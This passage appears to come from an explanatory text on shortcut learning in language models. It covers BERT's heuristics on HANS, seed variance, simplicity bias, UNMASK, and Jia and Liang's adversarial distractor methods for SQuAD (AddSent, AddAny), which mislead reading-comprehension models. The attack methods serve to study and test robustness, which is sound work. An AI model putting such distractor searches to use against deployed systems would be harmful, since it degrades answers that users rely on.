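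They then tested a BERT model that had reached 84% on MNLI.

| Heuristic | BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs (%) | BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

A model that always answered "entailment" would score 100% on the entailed pairs and 0% on the non-entailed pairs, and BERT came close to that. When the subject and object had swapped places, BERT got every pair wrong. Three older models did even worse than BERT on most of the non-entailed pairs.

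Confusing sentences alone don't seem to explain BERT's errors on HANS. People did find the sentences harder than MNLI, and 95 online workers averaged 76%. But the workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), while nearly all of BERT's errors went in one direction. Three linguists who had not seen HANS before averaged 97%.

BERT can learn the grammar that HANS tests. McCoy and colleagues showed this by adding 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data, an increase of about 8%. The retrained BERT scored close to 100% on every part of HANS and did no worse on MNLI. Its earlier failure therefore came from the original training data, which had too few examples that required this grammar, rather than from an inability to represent it.

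The retrained model could also have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment, leaving some templates out of training. BERT correctly distinguished "certainly" from "probably" without having seen either template. But when the training data included passive premises only in non-entailed pairs, it got every entailed passive wrong. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

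### Variation between training runs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times and found that one model's score on HANS was a poor predictor of another's. All the runs started from the same pre-trained parameters and used the same training examples. They differed only in the random starting values of the small output layer and the order of the examples.

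| Test data | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, non-entailed, lexical overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| HANS, non-entailed, subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| HANS, non-entailed, constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 |

The lexical overlap row includes the pairs with swapped subject and object, on which the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. On ordinary MNLI pairs, however, two models agreed on the label 93% of the time on average.

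McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many parameter settings fit the MNLI training data about equally well, so small random differences in training determine which one a model ends up with. Some later evidence supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study of the same 100 models in which Juneja and colleagues found that the models that did relatively well on lexical overlap and those that failed lay in separate "basins", regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Further training by small steps would then be unlikely to move a model from one basin to the other.

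The standard deviation across runs on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs was 12 percentage points, so if a new method beats a baseline by ten points in a single run of each, the difference could easily be luck.

### What a cue does to the loss

A small example shows why training produces shortcuts. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples with two equally common labels. A cue points to the correct label in 900 of them and to the wrong one in the other 100, which makes it about as accurate as lexical overlap is in MNLI. The losses below use natural logarithms.

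- A model that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is 0.693.
- A model that uses only the cue does best by giving a probability of 0.9 to the label the cue indicates. Its loss is 0.105 on the 900 regular examples and 2.303 on the 100 counterexamples, and the average is 0.325.
- A model that reasons correctly and gives every correct label a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 0.010.

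The cue alone therefore achieves a little over half of the possible improvement, with no reasoning at all.

With this loss, each example pushes on the model's output with a strength of one minus the probability of the correct label. At the start, every example has a strength of 0.5, so the 900 regular examples push the model towards using the cue with a total strength of 450, and the 100 counterexamples push against it with a total strength of 50. Reliance on the cue grows until the model gives the label the cue predicts a probability of 0.9. At that point the two groups balance, since 900 × 0.1 and 100 × 0.9 are both 90.

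All 1,000 examples also push the model towards the correct reasoning, because it gives the right answer on every one. The total strength of this push is 500 at the start, but only 180 once the model has learned the cue, because most examples already have a low loss. If the cue were right 99% of the time, the total would fall to about 20. Half of the remaining push comes from the counterexamples, where the cue is wrong, and a model with many parameters can also lower the loss on those by memorising them.

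The example doesn't explain why the model would learn the cue first. At the start, the push towards correct reasoning (500) is stronger than the net push towards the cue (400), so if both were equally easy to learn, the model would learn the correct reasoning faster. The model learns the cue first only if the cue is easier to learn.

### Simplicity bias

There is good evidence that neural networks learn easy features first, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data in which they controlled how simple each feature was. In their simplest feature, positive examples had high values and negative examples had low ones, so a single threshold separated them. In a more complex feature, the labels alternated across five ranges of values, so a classifier needed four thresholds. Each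 feature alone was enough to predict every label.

To find out which features a trained network used, researchers shuffled the values of a feature among the test examples. The network did no better than guessing when the simple feature was shuffled, but shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Networks did learn the complex features when the simple one was absent.

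Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature less reliable, so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature still predicted all of them. The networks continued to use only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. They scored at least 98% on their training data, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions, as the worked example allows.

Results for images were similar. Each picture showed a handwritten digit above a photo of a vehicle, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicle photos on their own with 95% accuracy.

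These datasets are all artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there was no general and rigorous definition of a "feature", so earlier studies used data in which the features were easy to identify. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. For text, it seems plausible that noticing shared words is simpler than working out who visited whom, but this is an assumption. The 100 BERT models also did not all show the complete neglect of complex features that Shah and colleagues observed, since some handled most of the swapped subjects and objects correctly.

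### A proof for the XOR model

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that a network can learn a cue first and then fail to learn the correct rule. Each example is a list of *d* inputs, each either +1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two inputs differ and negative if they are the same. This rule is exclusive or (XOR), the function in Schwartz and Stanovsky's example. The third input is the cue, which matches the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining inputs are random noise.

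The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, which uses a small batch of examples at each step. Every batch is new, so the network cannot succeed by memorising. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that, as *d* grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong, even after about as many steps as the same network would need to learn XOR without the cue.

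The proof follows the training in stages.

1. In a very short first stage, the network's weights on the cue take on the right signs, so that every neuron uses the cue in the helpful direction.
2. Reliance on the cue then grows exponentially. The weights for XOR can grow at a similar rate, but the additional push they receive at each step is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, so they stay far behind.
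3. Once the cue is strong, the network is confident and correct on nearly all examples. The push towards XOR becomes exponentially small. This is the fall from 500 to 180 in the worked example, taken much further.

The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that λ is much smaller than 1/log *d*, so the share of counterexamples shrinks to zero as the number of inputs grows. It also assumes small initial weights and large batches. Real datasets have a fixed share of counterexamples, and a pre-trained language model does not start from small random weights.

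For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation instead of a full proof. When counterexamples were common enough, some neurons did learn XOR later in training, while others continued to use the cue. In the calculation, which follows a single neuron, the weight for XOR grows at the rate

*R* = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

*R* is about 0.40 with 10% counterexamples and about 0.09 with 1%. With a tenth as many counterexamples, the correct rule grows roughly four times more slowly, but it still grows. A model that relies on a shortcut early in training may therefore rely on it less if training continues.

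### Counterexamples and pre-training

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found something similar when they fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of the usual three or four. Overall accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after three to five epochs, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, as did accuracy on MNLI's own counterexamples, the non-entailed pairs with high word overlap. People who stop training when overall accuracy levels off will therefore stop before the model has learned all it can from these counterexamples.

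Tu and colleagues also compared models with different amounts of pre-training. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers trained it on ten times as much text. The HANS scores below cover entailed and non-entailed pairs together, so a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%.

| Model | Text used in pre-training | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
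| BERT-base without pre-training | None | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Even pre-trained models can depend on the counterexamples in their training data. Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the MNLI training data, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. After they had removed a small part of the data, most of the pre-trained models did little better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect.

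Pre-training seems to help a model learn more from the few examples that contradict a shortcut. In MNLI, for instance, non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise contradict the shortcut that word overlap implies entailment. By one count, only 727 of the 393,000 training pairs are of this kind. (McCoy and colleagues found 261, presumably because they counted differently.) Pre-training may help because the model already represents subjects and objects, which makes the correct rule simpler for it than for a model trained from scratch.

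A few hundred counterexamples are not always enough. Tu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a dataset of question pairs, where the task is to decide whether both questions mean the same thing. Two questions with the same words usually have the same meaning, but "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" do not. The training data had 247 such counterexamples. On a challenge set of these pairs, the best pre-trained model averaged only 43%, about two points above a BERT without pre-training.

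The likely reason is that these pairs are harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on the question pairs. HANS sentences come from a small number of templates, while the questions are longer and more varied. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on how difficult the correct distinction is, so we cannot tell whether a dataset has enough from the percentage of counterexamples alone.

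### UNMASK: from correlation to use

HANS tests for heuristics its creators thought of in advance. The four-stage method in *UNMASK* searches for others automatically and then checks whether a particular model uses them.

1. **Proposal.** A language model, GPT-4o, reads training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the hypothesis contains "never" or "not".
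2. **Statistical filtering.** The method repairs faulty programs, merges near-duplicates and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For MNLI, this reduced 625 suggestions to ten.
3. **Verification.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The pattern's program checks that it has gone, and a second language model judges the label without knowing what it should be. If the tested classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the method counts the pattern as one that the classifier uses.
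4. **Debiasing.** The same programs sort the training examples into groups, which researchers can use to retrain the classifier.

The rewriting is necessary because patterns occur together. A pair with "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis also has a negation in the hypothesis, and a classifier might be responding only to the negation. Before the rewriting, *UNMASK* checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong. All ten patterns passed this weaker test for both BERT and RoBERTa. Verification then confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

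The table lists all ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent. The third-to-last column shows the average fall in BERT's probability for the label after the rewriting.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Fall (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
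| Over half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
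| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 6.7 | Yes | No |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, but a negative one in only one of them | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | No | No |

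The pattern with the strongest correlation is the only one that verification did not confirm for either model. *UNMASK* takes this as a sign that models do not always use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this case is weak evidence for it. BERT may well rely on the pattern, since the test had only 27 rewritten pairs and the fall of 7.4 points was as large as the falls for some confirmed patterns.

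The confirmed results also have limits. When an example contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so each fall is an upper bound on what one pattern contributes. Some rewrites may also have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI examples and judged that the label still held in 45. The other five were borderline, such as one where "never" was softened to "rarely". If a tenth of the labels did change, even a perfect classifier's probability for the old label would fall by up to ten points on average. Changed labels cannot fully explain the falls, though, because RoBERTa was tested on the same rewritten examples and its predictions hardly changed for three of the patterns.

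Film reviews served as a check that the method does not confirm every pattern it finds. The filter found ten patterns in each of two review datasets, nearly all of them lists of words like "excellent" or "terrible". Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and verification confirmed none. BERT's probabilities changed by less than one point on average when the words were removed but the opinion remained. A word such as "amazing" can therefore predict the label well without the classifier depending on it.

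The most effective debiasing method on NLI was a variant of the ensemble training that Clark and colleagues introduced. It raised overall accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa, while BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. BERT still got most of the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs wrong. On non-entailed lexical overlap pairs it averaged 55% over three runs, with a standard deviation of about 19 points. BERT's gain also looks smaller next to the 62.5% that Tu and colleagues obtained just by fine-tuning for longer, although the two training set-ups differed in other ways.

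*UNMASK* also covers a dataset for recognising toxic online comments. Classifiers tend to treat a mention of a religion, an ethnic group or a sexual orientation as a sign of toxicity. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of a label and a mentioned identity. Retraining only the final layer on balanced groups raised it from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. RoBERTa started out below BERT on this task, so the additional pre-training that helped it on HANS had not made it less reliant on shortcuts in general.

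## Jia and Liang's distractor sentences

One paragraph in SQuAD is about the oldest quarterbacks to play in the Super Bowl. Peyton Manning set the record at 39, passing John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a neural model called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean" instead.

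A careful reader would ignore the new sentence, because it is about a different game and gives a shirt number instead of an age. But it contains a quarterback's name, a number close to 38, and the word "Bowl" followed by a Roman numeral. Jia and Liang suspected that models trained on SQuAD relied largely on such resemblances. They tested this by altering existing test questions, so every altered question had an original for comparison.

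### Adversarial accuracy

An adversary, in Jia and Liang's sense, is a procedure that alters test examples to make a model fail. It takes a paragraph *p*, a question *q* and the correct answer *a*, and returns altered versions *p*′, *q*′ and *a*′. It may also use the model *f*, for instance to try several alterations and keep the most damaging one. If *v* is the F1 score on one question, *N* is the number of questions and *A* is the adversary, then

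standard accuracy = (1/*N*) × the sum of *v*((*p*, *q*, *a*), *f*) over all questions

adversarial accuracy = (1/*N*) × the sum of *v*(*A*(*p*, *q*, *a*, *f*), *f*) over all questions

Both are average F1 scores. The only difference is that the adversary alters each example before the model sees it.

An adversary's altered example must meet two conditions. First, it must be valid, so that a person would still judge *a*′ to be the correct answer to *q*′. Otherwise even a perfect reader would lose points. Second, it must be close to the original, so that a new error comes from the alteration and not from an unrelated, harder question. Jia and Liang did not define a measure of closeness.

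All of Jia and Liang's adversaries add text *s* to the end of the paragraph and leave the question and answer unchanged, so the altered example is (*p* + *s*, *q*, *a*). They considered this position somewhat arbitrary, but avoided the beginning because readers expect a paragraph to open with its topic, and the middle because a new sentence there could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

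### Overstability and oversensitivity

Adversarial examples were already familiar from image recognition, where they reveal oversensitivity: a change too small for a person to notice alters the model's answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described a fast way to find such changes. Their method calculates whether a higher or lower value for each pixel would increase the model's loss, and moves every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

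change = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image)

In one case, this changed a network's answer for a photo of a panda from "panda" (58% confidence) to "gibbon" (99% confidence), though the original and altered photos look identical.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have an average size of *m*, the change moves the total by ε × *m* × *n*. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the total moves by 7, although no input moves by more than 0.007.

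Adversarial tests of image models work because tiny changes to an image leave its content the same. In text, replacing a single word often changes the meaning, and programs in 2017 could not paraphrase sentences reliably. Jia and Liang therefore used edits that change the meaning and looked for models that failed to react to the change.

The sentence "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" would answer the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" Changing two words gives "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881," which does not answer it. A model that still answers "Chicago" has missed the change in meaning, a weakness Jia and Liang call overstability.

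Image models can be overstable too. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that these models ignore many changes that matter to the task and react to changes that do not. Reducing one weakness can worsen the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that image models trained to resist even very small changes were more likely than undefended models to miss changes that mattered.

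### AddSent and AddOneSent

AddSent, the main adversary, generates a grammatical sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. It has four steps, which Jia and Liang illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It replaces names and numbers with close neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie near each other. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
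2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one fake answer for each, such as "Jeff Dean" for a person. The real answer here is a proper noun that the software could not classify as a particular kind of name, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the changed question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
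4. Five online workers each correct the statement's grammar, which gives up to five versions. Three other workers remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent then runs the model on every approved version and keeps the one with the lowest F1. If the first step finds no word to change, or if the workers approve no version, the question stays in the test without a distractor and still counts toward the AddSent score.

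AddOneSent is a simpler variant that adds one of the approved versions at random. It needs no access to the model, so every model gets the same distractors.

The fourth step seems to have kept the examples valid. Jia and Liang read 100 randomly chosen distractors that had misled BiDAF and found only one that could count as an answer to the question. In that one, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which left the meaning almost unchanged. Another seven had small grammatical errors, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

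### AddAny and AddCommon

AddAny adds ten words that need not form a sentence, chosen by a search to lower one particular model's score as much as possible.

The search starts with ten random words from a list of the 1,000 most common English words. It goes through the ten positions in random order, and at each one it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question. It keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1, which is the average F1 over all possible answers, weighted by the model's probability for each. The search ends when the model's most probable answer has an F1 of zero. If this hasn't happened after three passes, it adds four new random sequences and continues with all of them for up to three more passes.

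For a ten-word question, this means 30 candidates at each position and 300 model queries per pass. The first three passes take 900 queries. The last three use five sequences, so they take another 4,500 if the search runs to the end.

AddAny needs the model's probabilities as well as its answers. Changing one word often leaves the answer the same, but it may slightly lower the probability of the correct answer, which shows that the change helped. AddAny still needs less access to the model than Goodfellow and colleagues' method, which uses gradients.

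Jia and Liang's conference slides show a search on the Tesla question, whose correct answer is "Prague". The search began with "heavy industry art countries applied design theory even medical process". It ended with "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move", and BiDAF answered "medical". Jia and Liang did not have workers check these strings, reasoning that meaningless text cannot support a wrong answer. They read 100 of the strings that had misled BiDAF and found none that contradicted the correct answer.

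AddCommon tests whether the same search can distract a model without using the question's words. For the Tesla question, it produced "finally back would move york hotel through then immediately later", and BiDAF answered "york hotel".

| Adversary | Text added to the paragraph | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | A random approved sentence | None |
| AddSent | The most damaging approved sentence | Its answers on up to five versions |
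| AddAny | Ten common words or question words | Its answer probabilities on up to thousands of versions |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Its answer probabilities on up to thousands of versions |

### Results for sixteen models

Jia and Liang used 1,000 randomly chosen questions from SQuAD's development set, because the test set was not public. They developed the adversaries with two model designs, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. Each design had a single-model version and an ensemble version, which combines the predictions of several models.

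| Model | Original F1 | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 | 52.6 | 2.7 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 51.0 | 11.7 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 38.9 | 7.6 |

The average F1 of these four models fell from 75.7 to 31.3 under AddSent, to 46.1 under AddCommon and to 6.7 under AddAny. With enough queries, the AddAny search could therefore find ten words that made a model answer almost any question wrongly.

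Adversaries developed on four models might exploit peculiarities of those four. Jia and Liang therefore ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve published models that they had not used during development. They left out AddAny because probabilities were not available for all twelve.

| Model | Original F1 | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| SEDT, ensemble | 80.1 | 46.5 | 35.0 |
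| Mnemonic Reader, ensemble | 79.1 | 55.3 | 46.2 |
| Ruminating Reader | 78.8 | 47.7 | 37.4 |
| jNet | 78.6 | 47.0 | 37.9 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| ReasoNet, single | 78.2 | 50.3 | 39.4 |
| MPCM, single | 77.0 | 50.0 | 40.3 |
| SEDT, single | 76.9 | 44.8 | 33.9 |
| RaSOR | 76.2 | 49.5 | 39.5 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 45.1 | 37.8 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |

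Across all sixteen models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent. This 39-point fall is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of an average F1 over 1,000 questions is at most about 1.6 points.

Models' scores on the original SQuAD data poorly predicted their scores under AddSent. The ReasoNet ensemble beat the Dynamic Chunk Reader by almost 12 points on the original data but by less than two under AddSent. Combining several BiDAF models raised the original F1 by 4.5 points but made no difference under AddSent. Some of the progress researchers had measured on SQuAD therefore did not carry over to paragraphs with a distractor.

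The two versions of the Mnemonic Reader did best under AddSent, about six points ahead of the next model. Both have a component that relates distant parts of the paragraph to each other, and Jia and Liang suggest that this helps the models find all the evidence for the correct answer. Jia and Liang did not test this explanation, for instance by removing the component.

### Human scores

Jia and Liang also tested people, because the models' errors would be weak evidence of shortcuts if the distractors misled people too. They showed each question and paragraph to three online workers and took the majority answer, or a random one if all three disagreed. They did not test people on AddAny because its search needs too many answers to the same question.

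| Test | Human F1 | Average F1 of the sixteen models |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 92.6 | 75.4 |
| AddOneSent | 89.2 | 46.6 |
| AddSent | 79.5 | 36.4 |

The human score of 79.5 under AddSent is misleadingly low because AddSent chooses its sentences by testing up to five versions of a question and counting only the worst result. People occasionally slip on any question, and a group is more likely to slip at least once when there are more versions.

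A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose workers get 7.4% of questions completely wrong, wherever the distractor is, and their errors on different versions of a question are independent. With one version of each question, they score 92.6. With three versions, their chance of getting all three right is 0.926³, or about 0.79, so the score falls to 79. With five versions, it falls to 68. Real errors are not independent, because some questions are difficult for everyone, but carelessness alone could account for a score of 79.5.

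The workers' wrong answers support this explanation. When they answered a question correctly in its original version but incorrectly under AddSent, the wrong answer came from the distractor only 27.3% of the time.

A trained model always gives the same answer to the same input, so it does not make random slips of this kind. Choosing the worst version lowers its score only if its answer changes with the distractor's wording. AddOneSent allows a fairer comparison because it tests both people and models on one version of each question. People lost 3.4 points on it, and the models lost almost 29.

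### Which distractors succeed

To find out why their four main models failed, Jia and Liang looked at the questions each had originally answered exactly right. When a model got one of these questions wrong under AddSent, its answer came from the distractor 96.6% of the time. The distractors were therefore supplying the wrong answers, not just making the paragraphs longer or more confusing.

In 5.0% of its failures, the single BiDAF model gave an answer longer than 29 words, the length of the longest correct answer in the development set. BiDAF predicts the start and end of an answer independently, so its answer could start in the original text and end in the distractor.

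Jia and Liang also took 100 distractors that had misled the BiDAF ensemble and sorted them by what had changed. A name had changed in 75 of them, a number or date in 17, and a word had become its opposite in 33. Some distractors belonged to more than one group. In another seven, the workers had made other changes while correcting the grammar. For one question, "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the distractor was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

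Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. A model that picks the closest match to the question would show this pattern. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, so an exact match elsewhere in the paragraph can be closer than the distractor. A correct answer under AddSent therefore doesn't prove that the model read carefully.

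Distractors were less effective on short questions than on long ones. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the ensemble's successes and 11.8% of its failures. Changing one word in a short question can make the distractor irrelevant, whereas a long question keeps most of its words after the same change.

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) used an attribution method to estimate how much each word in a question contributed to a later model's answer. The model had an ordinary F1 of 84.6. In a question about whose place Kubiak took after Super Bowl XXIV, the word "Super" contributed very little to the answer. A distractor about "Champ Bowl XXV" misled the model, presumably because the model hardly used the word that had been changed.

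The study then tested this idea on 1,000 question-distractor pairs whose questions the model had originally answered correctly. The distractor misled the model in 508 of them. Distractors failed in 63% of the pairs where a noun or adjective with a large contribution was missing from the distractor, compared with 40% of the other pairs. AddSent changes words regardless of which ones a model relies on, so it probably underestimates how often a better-chosen sentence could mislead the model.

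In one example, the question was "Who was Count of Melfi", and the distractor "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" had no effect. Replacing "Bracco" with "Melfi" was enough to mislead the model. The study lists five such replacements, but in three of them the new distractor was also at the start of the paragraph, so the restored word may not have been the only reason the model was misled.

#### Why SQuAD allows the shortcut

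Matching words rarely leads a model to a wrong answer on SQuAD's training questions. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) reports that the answer to most questions is in a sentence with a structure similar to the question's. *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, Jia's doctoral thesis (2020), notes that every question also has an answer in its paragraph. A model therefore only has to find the words that seem most related to the question, without checking whether the text answers it. For example, if the paragraph mentions only one year, a model can answer a question that begins "In what year" with hardly any reading.

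A question from Jia and Liang's slides shows how a distractor exploits word overlap: "The number of new Huguenot colonists declined after what year?" According to the paragraph, some Huguenots arrived as late as 1700 and "thereafter, the numbers declined". The correct answer is therefore 1700, but the supporting passage shares few words with the question. The distractor, "The number of old Acadian colonists declined after the year of 1675", matches the question almost word for word, and BiDAF answered "1675".

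Overstability explains this error well, because the distractor differs by two words from a sentence that would answer the question. It explains the AddAny and AddCommon results less easily, because a string like the one that led BiDAF to answer "york hotel" is not a slightly altered version of any answer. The added words also change the model's answer without changing the paragraph's meaning, which is closer to the oversensitivity of image models.

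In some AddCommon examples, the wrong answer did not appear in the added words. One question was about the law that sets the terms for judging the sanity of members of the Scottish Parliament. The added words began "english our programs industry religion", and BiDAF answered with the British Nationality Act 1981, which the original paragraph mentions for a different reason. Jia and Liang said in their talk that some errors were explainable while others were less intuitive.

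### Transfer between models

An adversarial image that misleads one model often misleads others, even if they have different designs or training data. Jia and Liang tested whether the same was true of their distractors. They chose sentences to mislead one of their four main models, then tested the other three on the same sentences.

| Adversary | Average F1 of the model the text was chosen for | Average F1 of the other three models | Range for the other models |
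|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.1 | 31.6–40.3 |
| AddAny | 6.7 | 51.0 | 25.0–60.9 |

AddSent's distractors transferred well between models. The four models averaged an F1 of about 43 with random approved sentences, and they scored lower than that with sentences chosen to mislead one of the other models. This suggests that the models shared much of the same weakness.

The words AddAny chose for one model were much less effective on others, although they still lowered the average F1 by about 25 points. The lowest score, 25.0, was for the single BiDAF model on words chosen for the BiDAF ensemble, which has the same design. Much of AddAny's effect seems to depend on the details of the trained model it targets. The score of 6.7 under AddAny shows how badly a model can fail when someone can query it thousands of times, but not how it would do on irrelevant text that nobody had selected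 for it.

### Retraining on distractors

To test whether training on similar examples would help, Jia and Liang generated a distractor for each SQuAD training question. They used the first three steps of AddSent and left out the crowdworkers because of the cost. They then trained one BiDAF model on the original and altered examples together, and another on the original examples alone.

| Test | F1 after training on original examples | F1 after training on original and altered examples |
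|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retraining seemed to work very well at first. It raised the F1 score under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4 and hardly changed the score on the original questions.

AddSentMod is a version of AddSent with two changes that should not matter to a careful reader. It puts the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end, and it uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". On this test, the retrained model scored only 39.2, less than five points above the model trained without distractors.

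In the altered training examples, the distractor was always the last sentence and always contained one of a few fake answers. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject those fake answers. It could therefore pass this test without learning to tell whether a sentence answers a question. Similarly, when McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on HANS templates, it came to treat every passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

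However, the model probably did not always ignore the last sentence. If it had, it would have missed every original question whose answer was there, but its F1 on the original questions fell by only 0.7 points. It may have learned a narrower rule, such as skipping a last sentence that resembles the question or contains a familiar fake answer.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) obtained a different result in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* when they fine-tuned a trained BiDAF model on distractor examples alone. Just 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on the original and altered questions, but its score on the original questions fell by 7%. They also suspected that the model was using the fixed position of the distractor. The larger loss fits this explanation, because when every training paragraph ends with a distractor, the correct answer is never in the last sentence.

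Liu and colleagues use such results to infer why a model fails a challenge set. If a few examples close the gap and the original score stays high, the training data probably lacked variety. If the gap remains, the model may be unable to learn the distinction. A fall in the original score suggests that the two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has an artefact that the other lacks. The original score fell for both models that Liu and colleagues tested with Jia and Liang's distractors.

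#### Varying the position and the fake answers

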